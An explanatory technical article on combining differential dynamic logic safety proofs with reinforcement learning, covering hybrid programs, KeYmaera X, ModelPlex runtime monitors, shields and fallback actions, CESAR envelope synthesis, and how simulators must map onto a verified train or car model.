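# Connecting verified hybrid-system models to reinforcement learning environments

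## Hybrid programs, safety proofs and reinforcement learning environments

A hybrid system alternates between discrete decisions and continuous motion. On a train, for example, a brake controller repeatedly decides whether to brake, and between decisions the train moves according to the laws of mechanics. Cars, aircraft, robots and chemical plants are also hybrid systems. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving what such systems can do. Engineers use it to prove that a controller keeps its system safe, such as by proving that a train never passes the point where it must stop.

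Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A learning program, called the agent, tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more reward. This process does not guarantee safety. A dL proof does, but it typically permits many actions in each situation and does not determine which is fastest or most efficient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combined the two by letting an agent optimise freely among the actions that a proof permits. This requires connecting a logical model to simulation software that describes the world in quite different terms.

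### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program describes a hybrid system in dL, using only seven kinds of statement. It reads much like ordinary imperative code, except that it can contain nondeterministic choices and differential equations.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Gives `x` the value of the expression `e` at once. All other variables keep their values. |
| `x := *` | Gives `x` an arbitrary real value. |
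| `?Q` | Checks the condition `Q`. If it is true the run continues, otherwise the run aborts. |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Lets `x` follow the differential equation for any length of time, zero included, while `Q` stays true. |
| `α; β` | Runs `α`, then `β`. |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either `α` or `β`. |
| `α*` | Repeats `α` any number of times, zero included. |

A run that fails the check `?Q` is discarded, not treated as an error, so `x := *; ?(x > 3)` sets `x` to an arbitrary number above 3. The seven constructs can be combined to form other familiar ones. For example, "if Q then α else β" is written `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`.

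A deliberately crude example from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how the pieces fit. A car sits on a line at position `p`, which must stay positive (imagine a wall at zero). Its controller sets the speed `v` directly, with immediate effect, and a negative speed takes the car towards the wall. The controller gets a turn at least once every `T` seconds. As a hybrid program:

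```
Ctrl  =  v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)
Plant =  t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

`Ctrl` picks any speed and keeps it only if the car would still be at a positive position after holding that speed for `T` seconds. With `T` at half a second and the car at 10 metres, every speed above −20 m/s passes. At 1 metre the limit is −2 m/s. `Plant` models the physics between two control decisions. It sets a clock `t` to zero and lets the car move for any duration up to `T`. Because the motion may stop before `T`, the model also covers a controller that reacts sooner or at irregular intervals.

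`Ctrl` is a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that permits a set of actions in each state. A proof about the envelope covers every concrete controller that stays inside it, including reckless or learned ones. The model leaves the choice of `v` open for this reason, and also so that a learning agent can learn how to make that choice.

### The safety formula and its proof

dL has two operators for talking about the runs of a program. The box formula `[α]φ` is true when `φ` holds after every run of `α`. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩φ` is true when `φ` holds after at least one run. As Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, puts it, the box expresses safety and the diamond liveness, the ability to reach a goal. Safety proofs about controllers nearly all have the same shape:

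```
Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe
```

If the system starts in a state satisfying `Init`, then however often the controller and the physics take turns, `Safe` holds afterwards. For the toy car this becomes:

```
T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] p > 0
```

If a property holds after every run of the car model, it also holds at every moment of the car's motion. This is because the differential equation may stop at any time and the loop may stop after any number of rounds, so every moment is the end of some run. Platzer (2025) notes in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that modellers write most hybrid programs this way.

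A box formula is trivially true of a program that has no runs, so an envelope that refused every action would count as safe. The toy car avoids this problem because `v = 0` passes the check whenever `p` is positive, which leaves the controller at least one permitted action.

To prove that a loop is safe however many times it repeats, one can use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and is preserved by every control cycle. Platzer's (2013) lecture notes *Control Loops & Invariants* explain why unrolling the loop is not enough. Unrolling means showing that the car is safe at the start, after one round, after two rounds, and so on. Each step leaves another loop to prove, so the process can find a counterexample but can never finish a proof.

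For the toy car the condition `T > 0 ∧ p > 0` does the job. It is identical to the assumption about the start, and it contains the safety condition `p > 0`, so the first two requirements cost nothing. Preservation takes some work. Suppose `p > 0` and `T > 0` before a cycle. The controller picks a `v` with `p + T·v > 0`. The plant then runs for some time `r` between 0 and `T`, and since the speed is constant the car ends up at `p + r·v`. The axioms of dL take the program apart in just this way, replacing the differential equation by its solution, until only arithmetic remains:

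```
T > 0 ∧ p > 0 ∧ p + T·v > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ r ≤ T  →  p + r·v > 0
```

The new position equals `(1 − r/T)·p + (r/T)·(p + T·v)`, a weighted average of the position at the start of the cycle and the position after a full `T` seconds. Both positions are positive, so the average is too. `T` never changes. The invariant therefore holds again at the end of the cycle, and the next cycle starts from the same assumption as this one.

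The argument doesn't depend on how many cycles have already run, so the result has no time limit. For example, an aggressive controller that always picks `v = −p/(2T)` halves the distance to the wall in each full cycle. Starting from 10 metres, it is within a hundredth of a millimetre of the wall after twenty cycles, but it never touches it. Simulating twenty cycles would give poor evidence about the twenty-first, whereas the invariant covers every cycle. Numerical methods that track the reachable states forward usually work with a fixed time horizon. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 tool competition whose predator and prey benchmark covered only 3.64 time units.

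The toy car is unusually simple because its speed can change instantly, so its invariant need be no stronger than the safety condition. A vehicle that needs room to brake can be in a safe position but moving too fast to stop in time, so its invariant has to include the stopping distance. In one of Platzer's examples, a car with position `x`, speed `v` and braking rate `b` must stay behind a point `m`, and the assumptions include `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`. Finding such a condition is often the creative part of the proof.

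KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that mechanically checks proofs in dL. Users build a proof step by step, with automated tactics for the routine parts. Soundness depends only on a core of about 2,000 lines of code, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but cannot produce a false one unless the core itself has a bug. Users have verified models of the US aviation regulator's ACAS X collision avoidance system, obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and US train control.

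Until recently, hard proofs also took a lot of expert time. Kabra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, propose proof tactics, run them in KeYmaera X and summarise what had gone wrong before trying again. The prover's own automation solved none of five difficult case studies. The language model solved two when given a plain list of its past attempts, and all five when given summaries, with a budget of eight runs and 24 dollars. One of the five, a reactor coolant system, had taken a human expert three days. Proving a model safe is therefore quickly becoming easier, but the proof doesn't establish whether the model describes the system one actually wants to control.

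### The environment in which an agent learns

In reinforcement learning the counterpart of the plant is the environment, the process that takes an action and returns a new state and a reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the cycle: the agent's policy picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses what it sees to pick the next action. When the observation reveals the full state, the usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the standard definition as a tuple of five things, which for a learning version of the toy car might be:

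- A set of states: the positions `p`.
- A set of actions: say the five speeds −4, −2, −1, 0 and 1 m/s.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each state and action. Without disturbances the car moves from `p` to `p + T·v` with certainty; with a slippery road the next position would be spread around that value.
- A reward for each state and action, for instance `−p`, if the car should park as close to the wall as it can.
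- A discount factor `γ` between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With `γ = 0.9`, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state. Learning means searching for a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum `r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …` averaged over all possible runs according to their probability.

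The standard definition of a Markov decision process assumes finitely many states, but real-valued positions can take infinitely many values. Fulton and Platzer use a version closer to dL. A state assigns a real number to each variable, as in dL, and a function `E` maps a state and an action to the next state. A Markov decision process attaches a probability to each outcome, whereas a hybrid program only specifies which outcomes are possible, and the box formula covers all of them, including the unlikely ones.

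The agent generally does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards beforehand, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. For example, the toy car might start 1 metre from the wall, with `T` at half a second, and pick one of its five speeds at random. At −4 m/s it ends up a metre behind the wall. At −2 m/s it ends up exactly at zero, which also violates `p > 0`. Two of the five actions are therefore unsafe, but an agent that has never tried them cannot know this.

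Adding a large penalty for crashes is only a partial solution. The agent receives the penalty after it crashes, and it may have to crash in several different places before it generalises. Even a fully trained policy only maximises the expected sum of rewards, and a small risk of a crash with a finite penalty can be outweighed by extra reward. Crashes during training are harmless in a simulator but not on a physical machine, and in either case the finished policy has no safety guarantee. Fulton and Platzer criticise most reinforcement learning methods for lacking such guarantees, both for the actions taken during learning and for the learned controller.

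### ModelPlex: from envelope to runtime check

The safety proof covers the envelope `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`. The code that picks a speed may be a C program or a neural network with millions of weights, and it is unverified. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this by turning a verified model into a formula that a computer can check while the system runs.

An obvious candidate for such a check is the safety condition itself. It is useless as a warning: by the time `p > 0` turns out false, the car has hit the wall. What one needs to know is whether the step that the controller is about to take is one that the verified model could also have taken. ModelPlex writes `p` for the value of a variable before the step and `p⁺` for its value after, and states the question with a diamond, "is there at least one run of the model that leads from the old values to the new ones?":

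```
⟨v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

This is the right question, but a program cannot evaluate it quickly, since it would have to search through possible runs. So ModelPlex applies the axioms of dL offline until the program has disappeared. The arbitrary assignment `v := *` becomes "there is a `v`", the check becomes a condition on that `v`, and the clock reset puts 0 in place of `t`:

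```
∃v (p + T·v > 0 ∧ p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺)
```

The equation `v = v⁺` reveals which `v` to use, and the quantifier goes away:

```
p⁺ = p  ∧  p + T·v⁺ > 0  ∧  t⁺ = 0
```

This is the monitor that Prebet and colleagues give for the toy car. The controller must not alter the position, must choose a speed that respects the envelope, and must leave the clock at zero. (The last part looks out of place, since the reset `t := 0` sits in `Plant`. It appears because ModelPlex skips only the differential equation when it isolates the control step, and the reset comes before that.)

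The result is an arithmetic formula, and evaluating it takes time proportional to its length. To guard against rounding errors, Mitsch and Platzer compute with small intervals instead of single floating-point numbers. For more complicated models, the derivation may produce a formula stricter than the original question. A monitor that uses this formula sometimes raises a false alarm, but whenever the formula is true, the model permits the step.

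The formula just derived is a controller monitor. It takes a state and a proposed action and tells whether the envelope permits that action in that state, so software can evaluate it before the car moves. A model monitor takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and tells whether the whole transition is one that the model allows, physics included. For the toy car the same derivation, with the differential equation left in, gives:

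```
p + T·v⁺ > 0  ∧  p⁺ = p + t⁺·v⁺  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T
```

Suppose the car is at 10 metres, the controller picks −4 m/s and half a second passes. The controller monitor's condition holds because the predicted position, 10 − 2 = 8 metres, is positive. If the sensors report 7.9 metres, the model monitor fails because the differential equation `p' = v` does not allow that position. The car is still far from the wall, but the proof no longer applies to this run.

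Mitsch and Platzer prove the converse, that if the run starts in a state satisfying `Init` and every observed transition passes the model monitor, then every observed state is safe. An exact equation like `p⁺ = p + t⁺·v⁺` is too strict for a physical car, so they recommend building the expected sensor error and disturbance into the model. They also derive a prediction monitor, which checks whether a bounded deviation from the model could make the next state unsafe. The deviation must be bounded because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality may depart from the model by any amount.

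When the controller monitor rejects a proposed action, the system still needs something to do. A fallback action is one known to be permitted, and for the toy car `v = 0` always is. A shield is the mechanism that removes or replaces rejected actions, and which of the two it does matters for learning. Suppose the car is at 1 metre, and a neural network assigns probability 0.6 to −4 m/s, 0.3 to −1 m/s and 0.1 to standing still. The monitor rejects −4 m/s. A shield that replaces the rejected action with the fallback stops the car. A shield that removes rejected actions leaves −1 m/s as the most probable remaining action, which is permitted and moves the car closer to its goal. Prebet and colleagues use "shielding" only for removing actions, while *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for monitoring with a fallback.

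Instead of using a runtime shield, one can try to prove offline that a trained network satisfies `p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0` for every position it might encounter. Prebet and colleagues also use this method, but it takes heavy computation, and it doesn't make training safer because it applies to a finished network.

### Two descriptions of the same car

All of these formulas use the model's variables, but real software uses different ones. Ishii encountered this when checking a dL model against Autoware, an open-source driving system with a conventional controller that involves no learning. Autoware's controller uses the vehicle's position on a map, its heading and a steering angle, and issues commands every 0.03 seconds by default. The verified model instead describes where the next target point lies relative to the car and how sharply the car's path curves. Ishii had to modify the controller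 to record the necessary signals, convert them to the model's variables, and then check the model's conditions on data from two simulators. The vehicle came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds.

A reinforcement learning environment poses the same difficulty, and the agent makes it worse by seeking out whatever the simulator rewards. The toy car's proof concerns `p`, `v` and the equation `p' = v`. A simulator of the same car might store the position as a pixel column, accept the action code 3 where the model has −2 m/s, and advance in fixed steps with an approximate integration rule. Before the monitor can check anything, a state mapping has to turn the pixel column into a value for `p`, and an action mapping has to turn code 3 into a speed. If either mapping is wrong, the monitor evaluates a correct formula on the wrong numbers. If the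 simulated car moves in a way that `p' = v` rules out, the proof doesn't cover that motion, even if both mappings are correct. What must hold between a model and a simulator for the proof to protect the agent, and what does the agent learn when it doesn't hold?

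## A train controller: deriving states, actions and a monitor from the program

Translating between a simulator and a formal model requires knowing exactly what the model's states and actions are. For the toy car, these were easy to guess because a state was essentially a position and an action was a speed. Feng and colleagues give a general construction that derives both from the text of a hybrid program and also yields a controller monitor and a fallback action. Their first example, taken from earlier work by Platzer and Quesel on train control, is a train that must stop before a given point.

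### The train model

The scheduler of a rail network assigns the train a point `e` that it must not pass. The driver gets a turn at least once every `T` seconds and has two options: brake at rate `B` or accelerate at rate `A`. With `x` for the train's position, `v` for its speed and `a` for its acceleration, the parts of the model are:

```
Init  =  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl  =  (a := −B)  ∪  (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
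Plant =  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe  =  x ≤ e
```

A train that brakes from speed `v` takes `v/B` seconds to stop and covers `v²/(2B)` metres in that time. If it starts braking at position `x`, its stopping point is therefore `x + v²/(2B)`. `Init` requires the stopping point to be no further along the track than `e`. The long test in `Ctrl` checks that this would still hold after the train accelerates for one cycle of `T` seconds, which would put it at `x + vT + AT²/2` with speed `v + AT`. `Ctrl` allows braking without a test. The condition `v ≥ 0` in `Plant` prevents a braking train from rolling backwards.

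`Init` also works as the invariant. While the train brakes, its position grows and its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate `v`, so its stopping point stays fixed. While the train accelerates, its stopping point moves forward and is furthest along at the end of the cycle, where the test in `Ctrl` has already checked that it is within `e`. Either way, the stopping point is still within `e` when the next cycle starts. The train is never beyond its stopping point, so `x ≤ e` holds throughout.

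In their simulations, Feng and colleagues use trains that accelerate and brake at 4 m/s², act once a second and start at 30 m/s. On level track, such a train at `x = 0` needs 900/8 = 112.5 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. If it accelerates for one second first, it covers 32 metres, reaches 34 m/s and then needs another 144.5 metres to stop, a total of 176.5 metres. With `e` at 180 metres, the test allows acceleration. With `e` at 150 metres, it doesn't, and the train has to brake for four seconds, down to 14 m/s, before it may accelerate.

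### States

A state in the induced state space gives a real number to each free variable of the model. A free variable is roughly one whose starting value can affect whether the safety formula is true. The free variables here are `A`, `B`, `T`, `e`, `x` and `v`. The acceleration `a` and the clock `t` are not free, because every cycle overwrites them before anything reads them. But carrying out an action writes a value to `a`, so in practice a state has to store these two as well, for a total of eight numbers.

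Four of the eight state variables, `A`, `B`, `T` and `e`, never change during a run. They count as state only because they appear as variables in the formula. A train at `x = 0` and `v = 30` with `e = 150` is therefore in a different state from the same train with `e = 180`. Treating these values as state lets one proof cover trains with weak brakes and trains with strong ones, and one monitor works for all of them if it receives the right values. However, half of the agent's inputs may then be constants, which is a nuisance for learning, and the proof must also show that each cycle preserves facts like `A > 0`.

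Feng and colleagues therefore treat constants separately in their full specification language. A constant has a value that is available to the software and that no program may change, so assumptions about constants hold in every cycle by definition. In their specification for a train with adjustable acceleration, `A`, `B` and `T` are constants, but `e` remains a state variable.

Keeping `e` in the state is reasonable because a scheduler may extend the limit while the train is moving. No statement in the model changes `e`, so a single run covers only a fixed limit. But `Init` is also the invariant, so if the scheduler moves `e` further away, the train's current state satisfies `Init` with the new value and the proof applies again from there. If the scheduler moves `e` closer than the stopping point, no controller can keep the train safe.

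### Actions

The action space comes from `Ctrl` alone. An action is a record of the choices that single out one run of the controller, and its definition follows the structure of the program:

| Part of the controller | Its action space |
|---|---|
| Choice, `α ∪ β` | The disjoint union of the two spaces: an action of `α` with the tag "left", or an action of `β` with the tag "right" |
| Sequence, `α; β` | The product of the two spaces: an action of `α` paired with an action of `β` |
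| Arbitrary assignment, `x := *` | The real numbers |
| Ordinary assignment, such as `a := A` | A set with one element, written `•` |
| Test, `?Q` | A set with one element, `•` |

The one-element sets are placeholders for statements that leave nothing to choose. The tags are needed to tell which side of a choice an action belongs to when both sides have the same action space.

In the two-way controller, the left branch is a single assignment, so it has one action. The right branch is a test followed by an assignment, so its only action is a pair of placeholders. The action space therefore has two elements, `(left, •)` for "brake" and `(right, (•, •))` for "accelerate".

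In another version by Feng and colleagues, the agent can pick any acceleration `u` between `−B` and `A`. Their controller also allows for a train that responds inaccurately to commands. If the train responds exactly, it becomes:

```
u := *; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A); ?(x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2B) ≤ e)
```

An action here consists of a real number and two placeholders, so the action space is effectively the real numbers. This controller is more permissive than the two-way one. With `e = 150`, a train travelling at 30 m/s may hold its speed, since braking after one second would stop it at 142.5 metres. It may also accelerate at up to about 0.92 m/s². The two-way controller forces the train to brake in the same situation because its only alternative is full acceleration.

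Tests have no effect on the action space, so `?(−B ≤ u ≤ A)` does not restrict it to the interval from −4 to 4. An acceleration of 1,000 m/s² is still an action, but the monitor rejects it in every state. In the two-way controller, accelerating is an action whether `e` is 150 or 180, but the monitor rejects it at 150 and accepts it at 180. Using a single set of actions for all states fits the standard definition of a Markov decision process. It also fits an ordinary neural network policy, which has a fixed number of outputs.

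### Carrying out and checking an action

Walking through the program with a given state and action yields the state that the controller produces. At a choice, the tag determines which branch to follow. At an arbitrary assignment, the number in the action becomes the variable's new value. An ordinary assignment works as usual, and a test leaves the state unchanged.

Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a controller that has nothing to do with trains:

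```
(x := *; y := *; ?(x ≥ y))  ∪  (x := 0; ((y := *; ?(y ≥ 0)) ∪ y := −1))
```

Its action space contains pairs of real numbers for the left branch, plus single real numbers and one extra element for the right branch. The action `(right, (•, (left, (8, •))))` takes the right branch, sets `x` to 0, takes the left branch inside it, chooses 8 for `y` and performs the test. From `x = 3` and `y = 7`, it produces `x = 0` and `y = 8`.

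This procedure doesn't check whether the tests are true. It returns a resulting state even for an action that violates one of them. With `e = 150`, carrying out "accelerate" simply sets `a` to 4. (The train hasn't moved at this point.)

The controller monitor goes through the program in the same way but evaluates each test when it reaches it, using the values the earlier statements produced. If every test on the path is true, the monitor permits the action. For the two-way controller, it always permits braking and permits acceleration if the long inequality holds.

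The action already lists every choice, so this derivation has no "there is a `v`" to eliminate, unlike the ModelPlex derivation for the toy car. Feng and colleagues chose this form because it is easier to explain, and they regard the two methods as similar in spirit. In their experiments with a train on a slope, the entire shield took 2.44 milliseconds per simulation step, including 2.38 milliseconds to estimate the slope.

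The inequality also gives a margin by which an action passes or fails the monitor. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, suggests using this margin as part of the reward, so that the agent gets a warning before anything goes wrong. For the train, the natural margin is `e` minus the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for one second and then braked as hard as it could. The margin is 3.5 metres with `e = 180` and −26.5 metres with `e = 150`, which means that in the second case the train would overshoot `e` by 26.5 metres.

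Suppose that `e` is 1,000 metres away and that an untrained agent chooses to accelerate every second. The monitor permits this nine times, which brings the train to 432 metres and 66 m/s, with its stopping point at 976.5 metres. Another second of acceleration would move the stopping point to 1,112.5 metres, so the shield brakes instead. It lets the train accelerate for one second when the speed has dropped to 6 m/s, and for one more after the train has stopped. The train then comes to rest at 996.5 metres, where the shield blocks any further acceleration because one second from a standstill would move the stopping point 4 metres, past `e`.

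### What the lemma guarantees

By Lemma 3.1 in Feng and colleagues, a computable monitor exists if `Ctrl` contains no loops, differential equations, quantifiers, box or diamond formulas, or function symbols such as an unknown slope `f(x)`. The monitor returns "true" for a state and an action exactly when carrying out that action is a run of `Ctrl`. If `Ctrl` also has at least one run from every state that satisfies the invariant, there is a computable fallback policy, which returns a permitted action in each of those states.

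The restrictions keep actions short and tests easy to evaluate. A loop could make an action arbitrarily long. A differential equation would give the action a duration, and the monitor would have to check the equation's condition at every moment of it. A quantifier inside a test would require the monitor to search over values instead of just calculating a result, and an unknown function would have no value for the monitor to use. These restrictions apply only to the controller. The plant may contain any differential equation that the user can reason about in the prover.

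The first half of the lemma doesn't assume that `Ctrl` is safe. It guarantees that the monitor agrees with the program, but only the safety proof shows that the program is right. For example, the test in the controller that picks any acceleration permits some unsafe actions. Suppose the train is at `x = 0`, moving at 1 m/s, with `e` 0.2 metres away, and the agent brakes at 2 m/s². The test gives 1 − 1 + 1/8 = 0.125 metres, which is less than 0.2, so the monitor permits the action. But the train takes half a second to stop and travels 0.25 metres, which is 5 centimetres past `e`.

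The formula is wrong because it calculates the train's position after a full second as if the train rolled backwards for the last half-second. This can be fixed by adding a test that, if `v + uT` is negative, `x + v²/(−2u)`, the point where gentle braking stops the train, does not exceed `e`. Feng and colleagues use this controller to introduce their specification language. It is not one of the case studies they proved in KeYmaera X, and no sound prover could have verified it as written.

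### Why some action must always exist

The second half of the lemma needs a proof of `Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true`, where `Inv` is the invariant. This formula means that whenever the invariant holds, at least one action passes all the tests.

The safety proof doesn't establish that some action is always allowed, since an envelope that allows no action also counts as safe. If someone deletes the braking branch from the train's controller, the safety formula remains provable. But at 30 m/s with `e = 150`, no action then passes, and a shield would have no action to substitute for the agent's while the real train keeps moving towards `e`.

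For the two-way controller the proof is trivial, since braking has no test. For the controller that picks any acceleration, full braking always works. Putting `u = −B` into its long test gives:

```
x + vT − BT²/2 + (v − BT)²/(2B)  =  x + v²/(2B)
```

The right-hand side is the stopping point, which the invariant requires to be within `e`, so full braking passes the test whenever the invariant holds. For `u = −B`, the extra test for gentle braking also compares the stopping point with `e`, so full braking passes that test too.

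The fallback is only as good as the invariant. For the train at 30 m/s, whose stopping point is at 112.5 metres, three values of `e` give the following:

| `e` in metres | Does the invariant hold? | Two-way controller permits | Any-acceleration controller permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | Braking | Nothing |
| 150 | Yes | Braking | −4 to about 0.92 m/s² |
| 180 | Yes | Braking and accelerating | −4 to 4 m/s² |

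In the first row, the two-way controller still permits braking, but the train will overshoot by 12.5 metres. When the monitor returns "true", the action is guaranteed to be safe only if the current state satisfies the invariant. The agent must therefore start in a state that satisfies the invariant, and the environment must behave like the plant so that permitted actions preserve it.

There are several ways to obtain the fallback policy. The user can write it down, as ModelPlex requires for the sake of speed. This costs little extra work, because anyone who proves that an action always exists has usually found one in the process. Software can also extract the policy from the proof itself, if the proof is constructive. The most general method uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. One replaces each choice in the controller with a new variable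 and asks the solver for suitable values. For the two-way controller, let `c = 0` stand for the left branch and `c = 1` for the right. With `e = 150` the formula is:

```
c = 0  ∨  (c = 1 ∧ 176.5 ≤ 150)
```

The only solution is `c = 0`, so the train brakes. With `e = 180`, both values are safe solutions and the solver may return either. The designer may not have intended a fallback that sometimes accelerates, which is another reason to write the policy by hand.

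### Where control envelopes come from

Platzer and Quesel found the tests in `Ctrl` by hand for the European train control system in 2009, using a procedure that *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes as systematic. According to that paper, engineers are good at listing the actions a system can take, but working out exactly when each action is safe is much harder, and most first designs fail verification.

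CESAR automates this step by filling in blanks that the user leaves in the train model for the invariant and the tests. A solution must make the safety formula valid and leave at least one action available wherever the invariant holds, the same requirement as in Lemma 3.1. An invariant that is false everywhere meets both requirements but is useless, so CESAR looks for the most permissive solution it can find.

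CESAR treats control as a game. One player, the controller, picks actions and tries to keep the train safe, while the opponent decides how long each cycle lasts and tries to cause a violation. The states from which the controller can win form the best possible invariant, but the game may go on forever, so CESAR can't calculate its outcome directly. It therefore starts with a game that is harder for the controller, who must choose one action and stick to it. Repeated cycles of braking amount to one long braking manoeuvre, which ordinary arithmetic can handle. The resulting condition is that the stopping point must lie before `e`. The test for acceleration follows from this condition, which must still hold at the end of an accelerating cycle.

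Restricting the controller to one action could make the result too cautious. For the train it doesn't, because if full braking can't keep the train safe, no other action can. Other systems have to switch actions, such as a benchmark robot that travels along one arm of a bent corridor and must then turn into the other. CESAR allows a limited number of switches for such cases. If the robot can cover more than the corridor's width between two decisions, it may miss the turn, and the invariant shrinks to the second arm.

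CESAR found the train's invariant and tests in 14 seconds, and KeYmaera X checked the result in 9 seconds. CESAR solved all eight benchmarks, each in at most 49 seconds. Kabra and colleagues showed that six of the solutions were the most permissive possible. The main obstacle to larger problems is quantifier elimination, which removes "for all" and "there is" from formulas about real numbers. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

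Language models can help with harder cases. In 2026 work, Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5 propose a condition for each point in the program, then used proofs to check that the conditions fit together. This produced envelopes for four of their five case studies. A wrong proposal fails the check, so the safety of an envelope doesn't depend on the language model being right.

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from numerical reachability tools, which calculate all the states a system can reach within a short time. These tools are fast, but they round numbers and nobody has verified their code. They represent sets of states as zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides. A zonotope consists of all points `c + Gλ`, where `c` is its centre, `G` is a matrix and each entry of `λ` lies between −1 and 1.

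The numerical tool proposes a zonotope of states and control inputs. One must then prove that the system, starting from any point in the zonotope, stays within the safety limits until the next control decision, and that at that moment some input puts it back in the zonotope. Hellwig and colleagues derive dL proof rules for both claims. To prove them, one encloses the motion in a polynomial with a guaranteed error bound and then shows that one zonotope contains another.

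Quantifier elimination is too slow to check the containment when each matrix has ten to twenty columns. Instead, a numerical solver finds a matrix and a vector that demonstrate the containment, and KeYmaera X only checks a few equations and inequalities. The rule leaves some slack to tolerate small rounding errors.

The evaluation is less complete than the theory. Hellwig and colleagues tried the method on a jet engine model and on a one-kilogram mass that a force pushes along a line, which is close to a train with adjustable acceleration. In both cases they checked the final containment by looking at a plot, although their rule would have allowed a formal proof. For the moving mass, the published error bounds are about a millionth per second, but the example allows disturbances of up to 0.1, so the enclosure covers only the undisturbed motion.

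Such an envelope also applies to only one set of numerical values, whereas CESAR's formula for the train holds for every positive `A`, `B` and `T`. Lemma 3.1 doesn't directly provide a monitor for the envelope's test, because the test contains a quantifier ("there is a `λ` such that…"). Software could still check an action by solving a small linear program at each control decision, but this would take more computation than evaluating the train's single inequality.

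## The same train in a simulator: when the safety proof carries over

The monitor protects the train only if the train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and then moves as the plant model describes. A reinforcement learning agent trains in a simulator whose author may never have seen that model. Feng and colleagues define how the simulator must relate to the model for the safety proof to carry over. They use the term "compatible environment" for a simulator that meets this definition, together with the functions that translate its states and actions.

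An example simulator of the train on level track stores the distance `d` left before the limit, in metres, and the speed `w`, in km/h. Code 0 makes the train brake, code 1 makes it accelerate, and each step lasts one second.

### Translating states and actions

The state mapping turns each simulator state into a model state. Here it sets `x = −d`, `e = 0` and `v = w/3.6`, so a train doing 108 km/h with 150 metres left has `x = −150`, `v = 30` and `e = 0` in the model. The monitor needs this mapping because its formula contains `x` and `v` but not `d` or `w`. The constants also need values, in this case `A = B = 4` and `T = 1`.

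A model state also contains the acceleration `a` and the clock `t`. No function can calculate `a` from `d` and `w`, because a train can reach the same position and speed by braking or by accelerating. The simulator therefore has to store the last acceleration and the time that has passed, even though neither affects what happens next.

The action mapping must turn every simulator code into a model action, so 0 becomes "brake" and 1 becomes "accelerate". If the simulator also had a code for coasting, the two-way controller would have no matching action, and we would have to remove the code or switch to the controller that can pick any acceleration.

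The action mapping must also be surjective, meaning that every model action has at least one code. The shield needs this because its fallback is a model action and the simulator accepts only codes. A reverse mapping picks a code for each model action, and translating that code back must return the same action. A code translated to an action and back may change, however, because several codes can share an action. For example, if codes 0 and 3 both brake at 4 m/s², the reverse mapping can always pick 0, so 3 would come back as 0.

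Surjectivity is stricter than safety requires. The controller that picks any acceleration has infinitely many actions, so a simulator with nine throttle settings can't have a code for each and doesn't meet the definition. But the shield uses the reverse mapping only for fallback actions, so a single code for full braking would be enough.

### Which transitions the model must cover

The main condition concerns what the simulator does after an action. Take a simulator state `s`, a code `c`, and any state `s'` that the simulator might reach from `s` under `c`. Let `m` and `m'` be the model states for `s` and `s'`. The condition is:

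```
If    m satisfies the invariant
and   the monitor permits the action for c in m
then  Plant has a run from the state that Ctrl produces to m'
```

Suppose the example train has 180 metres left at 30 m/s and the agent picks code 1. The monitor permits this because the train could accelerate for a second and still stop within 176.5 metres. After one second of acceleration at 4 m/s², the plant puts the train at `x = −148` with `v = 34`, so the simulator should return 148 metres and 122.4 km/h.

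The condition doesn't apply to states outside the invariant or to actions that the monitor rejects. The simulator can do anything in those cases, such as end the episode or let the train pass through the buffers, because a shielded agent never reaches those states or executes those actions.

Every simulator transition must be a run of the plant, but the plant may have runs that the simulator never produces. This is enough because the box formula in the safety proof covers all of the plant's runs, including those the simulator produces. The example simulator always advances by a full second, whereas the plant may stop after 0.3 seconds. A simulator with random step lengths between 0.2 and 1 second would also be compatible. The condition depends only on which outcomes are possible, so even a very rare outcome that the plant can't produce breaks it.

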